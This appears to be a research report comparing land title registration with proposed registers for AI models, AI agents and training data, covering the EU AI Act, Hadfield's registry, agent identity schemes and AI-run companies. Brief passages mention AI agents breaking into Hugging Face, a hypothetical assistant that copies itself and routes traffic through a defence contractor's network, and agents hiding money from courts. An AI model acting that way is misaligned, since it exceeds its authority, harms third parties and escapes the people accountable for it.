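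By March 2025 the register covered more than 89% of the land area of England and Wales, according to HM Land Registry, and it was still adding about 100,000 first registrations a year. Much of the rest has not changed hands or been mortgaged since the rules began to apply. It includes old family estates and land that councils and other institutions have held for generations. Owners can register this land voluntarily. A registry team has been comparing Nottingham City Council's records with the register to find unregistered land, and in May 2024 it registered the freehold of Nottingham Forest's football ground.

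The English approach depends on buyers who can afford the fee and lenders who insist on registration. In San Francisco Solano, mortgages were rare, and most buyers did not register even though they already needed to do so to get full legal title. A stricter rule alone would probably not have changed much.

### Hernando de Soto and James Scott

The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto made the best-known case for bringing informal land onto a register. In *The Mystery of Capital* (2000), he argued that poor people own a great deal but cannot borrow against it, because a bank cannot verify who owns an untitled house. He called such property "dead capital" and valued it at $9.3 trillion worldwide. He blamed the law for making ownership so hard to formalise. His researchers found that getting permission to build a house on state land in Lima took 207 administrative steps and almost seven years.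 He proposed that governments find out which rights local people already recognised and bring them into a single legal system.

James Scott, whose idea of legibility Hadfield borrowed, was more worried about what officials leave out. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott imagined a village where one family grows crops in a field, others graze animals on it after the harvest, and the fruit belongs to whoever planted the trees. A tax map with one owner for each plot cannot show this. The omission does harm mainly because courts and police enforce the official version, so the named owner can eventually fence the field and the others lose their rights.

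The evidence gives little support to de Soto's claim that titles help poor families borrow. In Buenos Aires, titles had very little effect on access to mortgages and none on other loans. Deininger and Goyal explain that a title helps people borrow only if land sells easily, lenders can foreclose and the borrower has a profitable project that lacks only collateral. Evicting a family from an $11,700 home may cost a bank more than it could recover. Still, de Soto seems to have been right that poor families benefit from title. In *Property Rights for the Poor* (2010), Galiani and Schargrodsky found that families with titles improved their walls and roofs, and their children were twice as likely to finish secondary school as children in untitled homes.

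Scott's warning fits Kenya well, as well as the herders whose seasonal rights go unrecorded. But a register need not harm people with weaker claims. Custom often prevents women from inheriting land, but Rwanda's programme recorded a woman as sole or joint owner of 86% of plots. Ethiopia's simple certificates strengthened women's rights and reduced conflict. Benin had better results when it clarified only the boundaries between villages and left each village to manage the land inside. That cost little and led to fewer fires, less tree loss and fewer disputes between villages.

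Reversion, the return of titled land to informal ownership, complicates both arguments. De Soto's proposal requires families to keep paying for formal title long after the titling programme has ended. Scott's argument requires the official record to prevail, but in San Francisco Solano most families who passed on land ignored it.

Galiani and Schargrodsky suggest giving poor neighbourhoods a cheaper system based on recording deeds, with paralegals and law students to help with inheritances and divorces. The idea is untested there. Peru's simplified registry had a different design but the same purpose, and people registered less after it ended.

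## What does registering an AI model establish?

Registering an AI model gives a government information about it and, under some proposals and laws, makes it lawful to sell. It does not establish whether the model is safe or who owns it.

### A confidential register with an off-switch

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, July 2023) proposed requiring developers to register any model at least slightly more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4, which had been released a few months earlier. Developers would describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model or the data files. The government would keep this information confidential, whereas the European Union's draft AI Act at the time called for a public database.

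Hadfield restated the proposal in 2026 and explained that the threshold marks the point where governments stop knowing what a model can do, which may or may not be the point where models become dangerous. A developer would only have to report the tests it had run, with penalties for fraud or incomplete answers. It would not have to run any particular test or meet a safety standard.

So far this is an administrative record, much like a tax map. If a developer gives the wrong figure for its training data, the error misleads officials but does not change anyone's rights. But the proposal would also make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or for a business to buy its services, so the entry is also a licence. Hadfield describes the power to suspend it as an "off-switch". The registry could suspend a model's registration if one developer disclosed a dangerous capability that other developers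 had not looked for. The suspension could take effect very quickly if customers' software checked the register every time it sent the model a request.

This proposal awkwardly combines registration for every developer who fills in the form with a power to suspend models whose risks are "significant enough". A medical regulator that strikes off a doctor can usually point to a standard the doctor has breached, but this registry would have no such standard and would have to decide which risks justify cutting off a model that thousands of businesses may depend on. A mistaken suspension would hurt those businesses as well as the developer.

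Suspending a model's registration also works poorly when its weights are public. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a model has no single point of access, so people who already have copies can keep using them. Law-abiding companies would stop if the law covered them, but Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model for its own internal work should have to check the register.

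### What would a developer file, and when?

McKernon and colleagues work out the details that the 2023 proposal left open. Hadfield is one of the four authors, so their report is a fuller version of the same idea and not independent support for it. They would have a developer file its legal name and address, the model's size and general design, the hardware and data used to train it, the security around it, its intended uses, the results of any tests, and the developer's plans for monitoring it after release. A model would qualify if it met any one of these conditions:

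- Its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.
- Its training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
- It uses at least 10¹² parameters (weights) at a time when running.
- Its training took at least 10²³ operations, and it either learned mainly from data on a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or has been shown to make such work easier.

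The developer would register before releasing the model. Earlier registration would give officials more time, but the information would be less reliable, and developers abandon many models without releasing them. McKernon and colleagues accept that registering this late leaves a gap, since during testing someone could steal the model's weights or the developer could lose control of it. After release, the developer would confirm or correct the entry twice a year, with simpler filing for new versions of the same model. In September 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed quarterly reports covering past work and plans for the next six months. McKernon and colleagues considered this too burdensome.

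A developer that failed to register would pay a fixed daily fine or a percentage of its annual turnover. The European Union's data protection law already allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. In 2023 Meta's Irish subsidiary was fined €1.2 billion, about 2% of its turnover. But McKernon and colleagues expect most of the pressure to register to come from customers, who would also face fines for using unregistered models.

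McKernon and colleagues say that the register should not include licensing requirements, because nobody yet knows which safety standards to demand. Even so, a ban on using unregistered models turns registration into permission to sell, which any developer can get by filing. The public could look up whether a model was registered, and the developer could display a certificate or logo. They mention a "stamp of approval" as one option. This is a bad name, because the registry would not have approved the model, just as the New York clerks who recorded the fake deed to the Empire State Building had not approved the deed. A hospital manager who saw an official logo on a medical chatbot might well assume that someone had tested it.

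### The European Union's database and list

The European Union's AI Act has separate arrangements for AI systems and for the largest models. A system is a product with a particular use, such as software that marks exams, and many systems can run on one model.

The Act provides for a database of systems used in "high-risk" areas, including education, law enforcement and the management of workers. Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, the company that provides a system enters the information itself, and the Commission maintains the database. Most of it is open to the public. A public authority should also register before it uses one of these systems, and private users may do so voluntarily, according to a recital published in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71*. Under *Article 49*, entries for some sensitive uses go in restricted sections that only the Commission and certain national authorities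 can see, while systems for critical infrastructure go on national registers instead.

A provider must register a system used in one of these areas even if it decides that the system does not pose a significant risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept that duty but shortened the entry. The provider no longer has to include a summary of its reasons or list the countries where the system is available. It must still document its assessment, and national authorities can ask to see it. But a parent can no longer use the database to find out why a company decided that its school software does not pose a significant risk.

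An entry in this database is an administrative record. Article 71 does not make the provider's statements conclusive or require courts to presume that they are true. Registration is also a condition of putting a high-risk system on the market, so it partly resembles a licence, but the Act's safety requirements apply separately. A school that finds its exam software in the database learns who provides it and what it is supposed to do, but not whether the marks are right.

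At the end of 2026 the legal position was confused. The Omnibus postponed the main rules for systems in these areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but not the article on registration, which is in a different part of the Act. In July, *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026) reported that the Commission would not set up the database until the second half of 2027. Companies may therefore have had a duty since August 2026 to register systems in a database that does not yet exist. They can reasonably answer that the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk were also postponed.

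The EU AI Act already imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", including assessing and reducing the risks. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class. This threshold is a tenth of the main one in McKernon and colleagues' proposal. Developers have had to notify the European Commission of such models since 2 August 2025, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

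*Article 52* of the EU AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its general-purpose model reaches the threshold for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that it will. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite reaching the threshold, and the Commission can accept or reject this. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, in which case the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment and must have new reasons. The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

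The published list has less legal effect than the presumption and binding decision suggest, because it only reports the result. The presumption depends on how much computation the developer used, and the Commission makes the decision. If an official accidentally left a model off the list, the developer would still have all the same duties, much as an owner under deed recording still owns a field that a clerk has indexed wrongly.

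### China and the United States

China announced its national register of algorithms in 2021 and has since extended it to generative AI. According to McKernon and colleagues, it covers algorithms that generate new content or that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provider reports its name, the algorithm's field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. Because the provider can file after the launch, the filing is an administrative record, not permission to launch.

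China has moved closer to licensing generative AI. Hadfield cites a 2024 draft security standard for licensing AI models that would require models to answer a set percentage of questions from a standard question bank "correctly". Unlike Hadfield's own proposal, this sets a standard for models to meet, but a licence is informative only about what the licensing body tests. McKernon and colleagues believe the Chinese register exists mainly to manage AI's influence on public opinion and prevent social disruption, so a model's presence on it is poor evidence that, say, its medical advice is sound.

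The United States has no registration regime specifically for AI, according to Hadfield. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest, requiring developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share safety test results. No model had reached that threshold as of September 2024, according to McKernon and colleagues. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

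California and New York have since passed laws that rely mainly on reporting. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, required large developers to publish their safety policies, publish a report when they released a new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, set a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.

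Reporting differs from registration in its consequences. A developer that reports an incident to California gives officials information, which at most creates an administrative record. The report does not create an entry that a customer could check before buying or that the state could suspend. A developer that fails to report may have to pay a penalty, but the failure does not make its model unlawful to use.

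### Who owns a registered model?

All these entries are administrative records, permissions or a mixture of the two. None of them determines who owns a model, although some include information about ownership. Under Biden's order, developers were to report who owned a model's weights, and McKernon and colleagues' form would record the legal name of the "developer/owner".

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, build a model together and then fall out. Alder registers it and names itself as the owner. If the model were a house in England, that entry would make Alder the legal owner. Under any of the AI regimes, registration would not change Birch's rights, which depend on the contract between the two companies and on copyright and trade secret law. A court might look at the filing, but it records only Alder's own claim to ownership.

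Unlike recording a deed, a filing would also not give notice or fix priority. If Alder sold the model to a third company, Cedar, a confidential filing by Birch could not warn Cedar, because Cedar is not allowed to read it. A public filing, such as an entry in the EU database, could in practice alert Cedar to a rival, but Article 71 does not treat the entry as notice or give it priority.

The entry could still affect the dispute indirectly where it works as a licence. Alder could start selling the model immediately, while Birch would have to file first. But that head start would not be evidence that Alder owns the model.

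### How complete are public registers of AI?

The longest-running AI registers cover the AI that governments themselves use. McKernon and colleagues trace the first significant one to a 2019 order by the mayor of New York City. City agencies had to list tools that used complex data analysis to support decisions affecting the public, with each tool's name, purpose and starting date. Later entries also covered training data and whether the tool stored identifying information.

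US federal agencies publish similar inventories. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 had given comprehensive information about every use, and the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries.

The United Kingdom has a standard form for describing algorithmic tools in the public sector, and it became compulsory for central government departments in 2024. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that public bodies had published only 33 records by January of that year.

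The American audit found faults in agencies' entries, while the British count suggests that many entries were missing. Neither figure gives the share of all AI tools that is registered, because that would require a separate, complete list of the tools. Both figures come from the early years of these schemes, and later inventories may be better.

An agency's AI tool works just as well without a register entry, so its staff have little reason to spend time on one. For a company, an honest entry could also reveal trade secrets or attract regulation. McKernon and colleagues accept that a register may be inaccurate or useless unless developers face consequences for ignoring it.

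Secrecy would make errors harder to find. HM Land Registry stopped some frauds after an owner or a member of the public noticed something odd. If only the developer and a few officials can read an entry, a former employee or an independent researcher cannot point out that it is false. McKernon and colleagues have good reasons for keeping some details confidential, since the locations of data centres could help saboteurs and capability test results could show criminals what a model is good for. Those reasons are much weaker for the company's name or the fact that it ran no tests.

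### Registering the developer instead

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the companies that build the most advanced AI rather than individual models. As an illustration, it suggests covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Ball and Ramakrishnan regard the amount of computation used in training as a poor guide to what a model can do. Their main example is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety plans for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The governor vetoed it that September. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, which became more capable by spending longer on each question, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly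 fell below the bill's threshold.

Thresholds also become too broad as computing power gets cheaper and ordinary developers start to cross them. SB 1047's sponsors tried to prevent this by adding a second condition, that the computation had cost at least $100 million. McKernon and colleagues expect to keep revising their thresholds, which they set to exclude every model released before 2024.

Even measuring the computation is difficult. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data for it. The total exceeds 10²⁶ only if the law counts both. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about training runs that fail and have to restart, and about models that might keep learning after release. Different states could answer these questions differently, and developers could arrange their work to stay just below the threshold.

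Instead of counting operations, a law could cover models that have dangerous capabilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for those capabilities. The last of McKernon and colleagues' four conditions has this weakness because it depends partly on someone having shown that a model can help with dangerous work.

Some risks do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or a disloyal employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. One model might be good at carrying out plans but know nothing dangerous about biology, while a weaker model from the same company has that knowledge but can't carry out plans well. Each might look acceptable in its own registry entry, but the two could be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan liken AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm,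 rather than to drug companies, whose pills stay the same after they leave the factory.

These are strong arguments against relying on a training threshold to decide who must register. Officials can follow spending more easily, and the list of companies that spend $1 billion a year changes more slowly than the list of leading models. But a small company that finds a much cheaper way to train a powerful model will escape a $1 billion spending threshold for the same reason that it escapes one based on computation.

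A register of developers would also do a different job from a register of models. It could give an injured customer the name and address of a company to sue, as company registers already do, but it would not show that the company's model had caused the injury. A registry also could not use it to suspend one faulty model without stopping everything else the company sells. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not rule out rules for particular models within a system that covers developers, so a law could use a company's spending to decide whether it must register, and then require it to list its models.

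## What does registering an AI agent establish?

Suppose an AI agent orders £9,000 of coffee from a wholesaler and names Finch, a chain of cafés, as the buyer. The wholesaler delivers the coffee, nobody pays, and Finch denies having ordered it. By checking a register of agents first, the wholesaler might have learned:

- which agent this is, and so whether it is the one that ordered and paid for coffee last month
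- who answers for it in law, which may or may not be Finch
- what it may do, such as spend up to £5,000 on supplies
- whether it can own money and be sued itself

Knowing one of these does not settle the others. The wholesaler might be certain that the same agent placed both orders and still have nobody to sue. Finch might admit that the agent is its own but deny that the agent had authority to spend more than £5,000.

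In 1996 the American lawyer Curtis Karnow proposed a "Turing registry" that would examine software agents, certify them for a premium that rose with the risk, and compensate people harmed by a certified agent. Registration would mainly have shown that the agent was insured.

There were few agents to register at the time. Even in 2026 Hadfield called it "still a question mark" whether the technology would become feasible, but that doubt is now out of date. In July 2026 the internet company Cloudflare reported that requests from AI agents had risen by more than 1,700%, according to Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026). That same month, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and investigators identified them as OpenAI's without a register.

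### Directories of keys and addresses

Software engineers have built or proposed several directories for agents. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, has a registry of the servers that offer those tools. Emerging Europe's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs* reports that researchers working through OWASP, a software security organisation, proposed an Agent Name Service in 2025 to help agents find and verify one another. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a token that links to a description of the agent.

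Systems like these usually rely on pairs of keys. The agent signs messages with a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key without learning the secret. If the wholesaler finds the agent's public key in a directory and the signature on the order matches, the order came from whoever holds the private key. But if the directory does not check names, a fraudster can list a key under "Finch Purchasing" and sign orders that pass the same check. Even if the key does belong to Finch, the signature does not show that anyone with the authority to let the agent buy coffee did so.

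*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a way to make identities harder to fake. It is one person's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Each agent would get a permanent identifier that nobody could reassign. At the two highest levels of assurance, the agent must also have a physical security device certified by its manufacturer. Each device can support only one identity, so someone who wanted a thousand such identities would need a thousand devices. The lowest level requires only software.

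The wholesaler would learn from this register that it was dealing with the same agent as last month, and how strong the evidence for that was. The register might not name a responsible person, because human operators are "accommodated but not required". Drake deliberately leaves questions of authority and reputation to whoever relies on the identifier.

Under Drake's proposal, no one could revoke an agent's identity either. Hadfield wants a register from which the state can remove an agent that breaks the law, so that businesses stop dealing with it. Both positions are reasonable because the entries serve different purposes. Drake's entry preserves an agent's history, which is most useful after the agent has misbehaved. Hadfield's is a licence, which an agent could lose while keeping its identity record.

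### A number plate for agents

In August 2026, Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, held a workshop for 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators, standards bodies and industry. The participants designed a register that Hadfield and colleagues compare to a licence plate system.

An agent registers with an independent registry, which ties it to a principal, the person or company legally responsible for it. The agent receives a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". In login systems, "pairwise" means each website gets a different identifier for the same user, so sites cannot compare their records. The identifier does not reveal the principal, but someone who deals with the agent can ask the registry to trace the identifier to the principal.

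The registry also holds a profile of the agent, which lists the AI models it runs on, the tests those models have been through, the agent's provider and principal, what the agent may do and who approved that. Counterparties decide how much of this they need. The wholesaler might ignore identity for a £20 order, confirm that an identifier exists for a £500 order, and ask for the principal's name and the spending limit before sending £9,000 of coffee. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive details and release them only through a legal process after the agent had caused harm.

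Hadfield and colleagues think this could start with voluntary adoption by industry, without new legislation or a new government body. That would make it quick to set up, but an entry would have no special legal effect. Without a legal presumption like the one about the keeper of a British car, the wholesaler would have to prove that the agent was Finch's, and the entry would be one piece of evidence. Its weight would depend on how carefully the registry had checked that Finch agreed to the entry, and the proposal does not specify how careful that check must be.

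A voluntary system would also miss some of the agents that worry Hadfield and colleagues most. They mention malicious owners who cover their tracks and agents that run themselves with no principal, neither of which has any reason to register. According to Hadfield's own paper on legal infrastructure, private registers can manage relations between their members and between the parties to a deal, but reaching third parties requires public registration. If Finch's agent damages a stranger's website, the stranger will have had no chance to ask for the agent's identifier.

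### AULA and the Torrens comparison

Blycha and colleagues designed their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA, to control what an agent does as well as to identify it. A public or commercially independent registry would register each agent as a "legal object" attached to one or more legally responsible people or companies. The entry begins with a "Genesis Contract", which records who owns the agent and how it came to exist. An "Agent Workforce Mandate", much like an employment contract, sets out what the agent may do, when it must refer a decision to a person, and how its authority ends.

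A separate piece of software, called the legal interlock, checks each legally significant act against the mandate before the agent carries it out. The interlock can allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a named person or forward it to the owner's central control system. If Finch had set a limit of £5,000, the interlock would have stopped the coffee order before it reached the wholesaler. Two companies that deal regularly with each other can load the same contract into both their interlocks and keep matching records of every payment.

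Blycha and colleagues come closest to describing a test when they discuss a filter that Kereopa-Yorke and Praino built for AI systems advising public servants. The filter improved all four models they tried, across about 12,600 scored responses in two Australian states. But Kereopa-Yorke and Praino limit their recommendations to single questions and answers and exclude agents, so their results provide little evidence about whether an interlock could keep a purchasing agent within its mandate.

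Blycha and colleagues cite Torrens title as a precedent because registration under it creates a right that is generally enforceable against anyone. They want the register to show who owns an agent, and they want that ownership to travel with the agent. However, they describe the rights it would record as analogous to property rights "within the digital walls and terms of the AULA" and compatible systems. A right that binds only people who have joined a system is closer to a contract right. If a thief sold a copy of Finch's agent to a buyer who had never joined AULA, the entry would not by itself give Finch any claim against that buyer.

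Torrens title binds third parties because parliaments passed statutes giving it that effect. Blycha and colleagues recognise that a register gets its legal effect from the rules around it, and they list the legislative basis for their own register as an open question. Until a legislature passes a similar statute, an AULA entry would be a contractual arrangement between participants and ordinary evidence for everyone else.

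A searcher would also learn less from the AULA register than from a Torrens one. The public part would record an agent's registration and any change in its ownership or legal status, but would not have to show whether the agent's authority was currently in force. The owner's control system would keep that information and send out revocations. A wholesaler outside the system could therefore find out that Finch owned the agent but not that Finch had cancelled its mandate that morning. MERS also divided mortgage information between public and private records, although AULA would at least keep changes of ownership public.

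### Werbach's three tiers

Under the designs so far, someone else owns the agent and is responsible for it. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a register that could also create something new in law, as a company register does. It would have three tiers, which offer more legal effect in return for more commitment.

Basic registration creates an administrative record that gives the agent a unique identifier and makes it visible to the legal system. From this record, the wholesaler would learn only which agent it was dealing with. Standard registration creates what Werbach calls a "legal-governance object", with defined attributes and legal protections that give owners a reason to register. One of these protections is limited liability, so an owner would normally risk only a limited amount if the agent caused a loss. Courts could remove that protection from owners who abused it.

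Full registration also requires the owner to post a surety bond, a guarantee that money will be available if the owner does not pay. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain, would administer the bond. To settle disputes, the owner must adopt a Ricardian contract, a legal agreement that both people and software can read. If Finch's agent were fully registered, the wholesaler would know before delivering the coffee that there was some money to claim.

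Werbach expects insurers to use the register to price the risks of different agents, which would attract more owners and make the system self-sustaining without government mandates. Werbach may be right that owners would register voluntarily, since companies already incorporate voluntarily to get limited liability. But only the law can cap what is owed to people who haven't agreed to a cap. Finch and the wholesaler can agree to limit what Finch owes on a coffee order, but a pedestrian injured by Finch's delivery robot has made no such agreement.

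### Companies run by AI

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a full legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. They begin with a story set in 2030, in which a user accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI knocks on the door, because the user's network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can work out which was responsible.

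The story raises two problems. "Thin" identity means connecting an agent's actions to a person, so that there is somebody to investigate or sue. "Thick" identity means telling the agents themselves apart, so that the law can penalise the right one. Arbel and colleagues think thick identity will matter more as owners supervise their agents less. An agent that needs money to reach its goal should avoid conduct that gets it fined, whether or not it feels anything about the loss. But a fine on one agent will not deter another with different goals.

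An A-corp is a company that people own and AI agents run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners must identify themselves when they form it. One or more agents receive its master key and can issue tokens with narrower powers to other agents. Suppose Finch forms an A-corp and puts £20,000 into it. The agent with the master key gives a purchasing agent a token that allows orders of up to £5,000 until the end of December. When an order arrives, the wholesaler's software checks the signature and the limit against a public register in a fraction of a second. The £9,000 order fails because it exceeds the limit.

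If the order were for £4,000, it would pass, and the A-corp would have to pay. It could not argue that the purchasing agent had gone beyond its instructions, because in law only the A-corp acted. This is simpler than the rules for human employees, where a court may have to decide what an employee's managers privately authorised, or what they led the supplier to believe. In an A-corp, a valid signature is in effect conclusive. That can be harsh on the company, because anyone who holds the master key can bind it, apparently including a thief who has copied the key.

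Arbel and colleagues also write that a change in an A-corp's ownership would take effect only when publicly recorded, "as with real estate", and they cite New York's recording statute. However, an unrecorded deed in New York still transfers the land, so their rule is much closer to title registration.

Signatures work less well for harm outside a contract. In the story, investigators can follow a signed purchase of a network-mapping service back to the A-corp and its owner. An agent that broke into the contractor's network without buying anything would have no reason to sign. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration will not be enough, because accident victims do not choose whom they deal with and some businesses prefer not to know. They would eventually require agents to act through A-corps for anything economically significant, and require businesses to check that agents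 do so. A business that failed to check might share the liability. The rules could start in areas such as finance and healthcare.

They are more speculative about thick identity. They do not try to define a single agent, which is difficult when software can copy and merge. Instead, they expect the A-corps that survive to behave like single agents with stable goals. They think an agent with the master key will share broad powers only with agents that have the same goals, since any other agent might spend the money on something else. A-corps that share power carelessly will run out of money and close.

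This is a plausible argument from how ordinary companies behave, but nobody has tested it on A-corps. And competition removes companies that lose money, which are not always the ones that do harm. An A-corp that profited from small frauds whose victims never noticed could survive for a long time and have very stable goals.

### Could legal personhood protect the owners?

A legal person is an entity that can own property and be sued in its own name, as a company can. Hadfield thinks that agents may need this status for much the same reasons as companies did. Tracing every transaction back to the individuals behind it is expensive, and holding one of them responsible for actions that nobody could foresee may be unreasonable. A public register would then be essential, because a court would need a formal record of which agent owned which assets.

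The main objection is that owners could use such an entity to escape their debts. Air Canada tried to avoid liability in a similar way, without any statute to support it, after a customer relied on wrong advice from its chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and held the airline liable. If the chatbot had been a separate company with £100 in the bank, the airline would have had a better argument and the customer might have recovered very little.

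Owners of ordinary companies have used this method. Arbel and colleagues cite *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a New York case from 1966 in which a taxi hit a pedestrian. The company that owned the taxi was one of ten linked to the same man, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance of $10,000. New York's highest court held that this arrangement, as described in the complaint, was not enough to make the man personally liable. Each of those companies needed two taxis, but an A-corp might need little more than a registration fee and some rented computing power, so one owner could form hundreds of them.

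Arbel and colleagues nevertheless favour limited liability. They point out that owners would still lose what they had put into the A-corp. Existing law also lets courts reach an owner's own assets in some cases, reverse transfers made to keep money from creditors, and hold owners liable for wrongs they commit themselves. Limited liability would encourage owners to register instead of releasing anonymous agents. They also argue that making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented would not deter anything.

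The point about encouraging registration is good, at least while registration is voluntary. The deterrence argument is weaker. Even an owner who cannot control an agent can choose whether to use it and how many copies to run, and unlimited liability would affect those choices. Damages also compensate victims for their losses, whether or not they deter owners. Arbel and colleagues would accept wider or even unlimited liability for owners if experience supported it.

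Disclosure on the register only partly answers the objection. Suppliers could look up an A-corp's owners and, if the register also showed its assets, refuse to deal with one that had no money, but a pedestrian can't do that. Hadfield therefore notes that agents with legal personhood would need assets or insurance to meet claims, and Werbach's bond serves the same purpose. Hadfield and colleagues doubt that personhood is necessary, because the existing law of negligence, property and companies can hold people accountable for their agents.

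### The Argentine and Delaware bills

On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, by the three A-corp authors, says such a company would have to declare in its charter that it is automated and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It would be liable with its assets for harm that its agents cause.

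An entry under the bill would therefore create a legal person for the wholesaler to sue, but it would not show which agents belonged to that company. The A-corp paper argues that a victim might be unable to find the right defendant, because the bill has no register of agents, no keys and no duty to disclose the owners. The paper is promoting its own proposal, but the criticism seems fair. If an agent orders coffee and disappears, a rule that makes the agent's company pay doesn't help the wholesaler unless the wholesaler can identify the company.

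President Javier Milei defended the bill in the *Financial Times*, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked it a few days later. Harari warned that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. The A-corp paper replies that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that the law can seize the assets of a registered company more easily than those of an anonymous swarm. It concedes that personhood without registration would be as dangerous as Harari fears. The reply works for agents that keep their money in the A-corp, but it is less convincing for an agent that earns money through a registered company and then moves it somewhere courts cannot reach, such as a hidden cryptocurrency wallet.

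Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, followed in July 2026 with a similar proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company", according to Hadfield and colleagues.

### Estonia and Singapore

Other governments are working on giving AI agents an identity without personhood. On 16 June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, approved an advisory council's proposal to give AI agents a personal identification code. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) gives examples of the limits it should be possible to set on an agent. One agent might only view data, while another could prepare documents, draw up a payment or act within a fixed financial limit.

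Estonia already gives people digital identities that they use to sign documents, so the agent's code would extend a familiar system. CPO Magazine describes the code as more like a tracking number with a log of permissions than a human identity number, and it would not give the agent a person's rights. According to bne IntelliNews' *Estonia plans world's first digital identities for AI agents* (2026), Michal has said it must be clear who is acting on whose behalf and who is ultimately responsible. The plan therefore covers the first three facts the coffee wholesaler needed, but not the fourth. However, it-daily's *Estonia Plans Digital Identities for AI Agents* found no timetable or concrete legal framework. It was not yet clear whether a supplier could rely on a permission in the log if the owner later disputed it.

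Singapore's government has been more cautious. On 4 November 2026 the MP Tin Pei Ling asked Parliament to consider a national digital identity system for agents, including a registry where different parties could verify an agent's identity and mandate. Jasmin Lau, a minister for digital development, supported the aims but did not promise a registry. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports Lau's view that people need to know who an agent is, what it may do and who is accountable for it. Lau said that agents can act for people but "cannot answer for us", so the accountable party cannot be the agent itself.

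The government is trying several narrower systems first. Its media and technology regulator is working with Google, Cloudflare and two other companies to see whether the internet's domain name system could identify agents across platforms. On its own, the domain name system would give an agent a verifiable address, but it would have the same limits as the other technical directories. The Monetary Authority of Singapore is developing a system with banks and AI companies to check an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, and to keep records for auditors. Lau said the government would assess whether a national registry might eventually be needed.

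GovTech, the government's technology agency, is building an internal register of the agents that public bodies use and the officers responsible for them. This is a much easier problem than the Finch's coffee case because the government owns or controls the agents and employs the officers. An official who finds a wrong name can ask a colleague to correct it.

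## What does a record of training data establish?

Hundreds of thousands of people can hold rights in a dataset of a million photographs. Photographers normally hold the copyright in their pictures, and whoever assembled the dataset may have a separate right in the collection. People who appear in the pictures may have privacy rights. The websites that hosted the pictures often have terms of use, which can amount to a contract that forbids automated copying. Someone who downloads the dataset gets a copy of every picture but none of these rights, much as someone who buys a novel gets no right to print more copies.

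A record of training data can concern several separate facts: where the data came from, who holds rights in it, what those people permitted, and whether a developer trained a particular model on it. Suppose Hana, a wildlife photographer, suspects that a company called Kite trained an image generator on her picture of a heron. Kite might be able to prove which website the picture came from without knowing who took it. It might have a valid licence for the picture but never have used it. Hana might be able to prove that she took the picture but not that Kite trained any model on it.

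### Public summaries in Europe and California

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what they must disclose.

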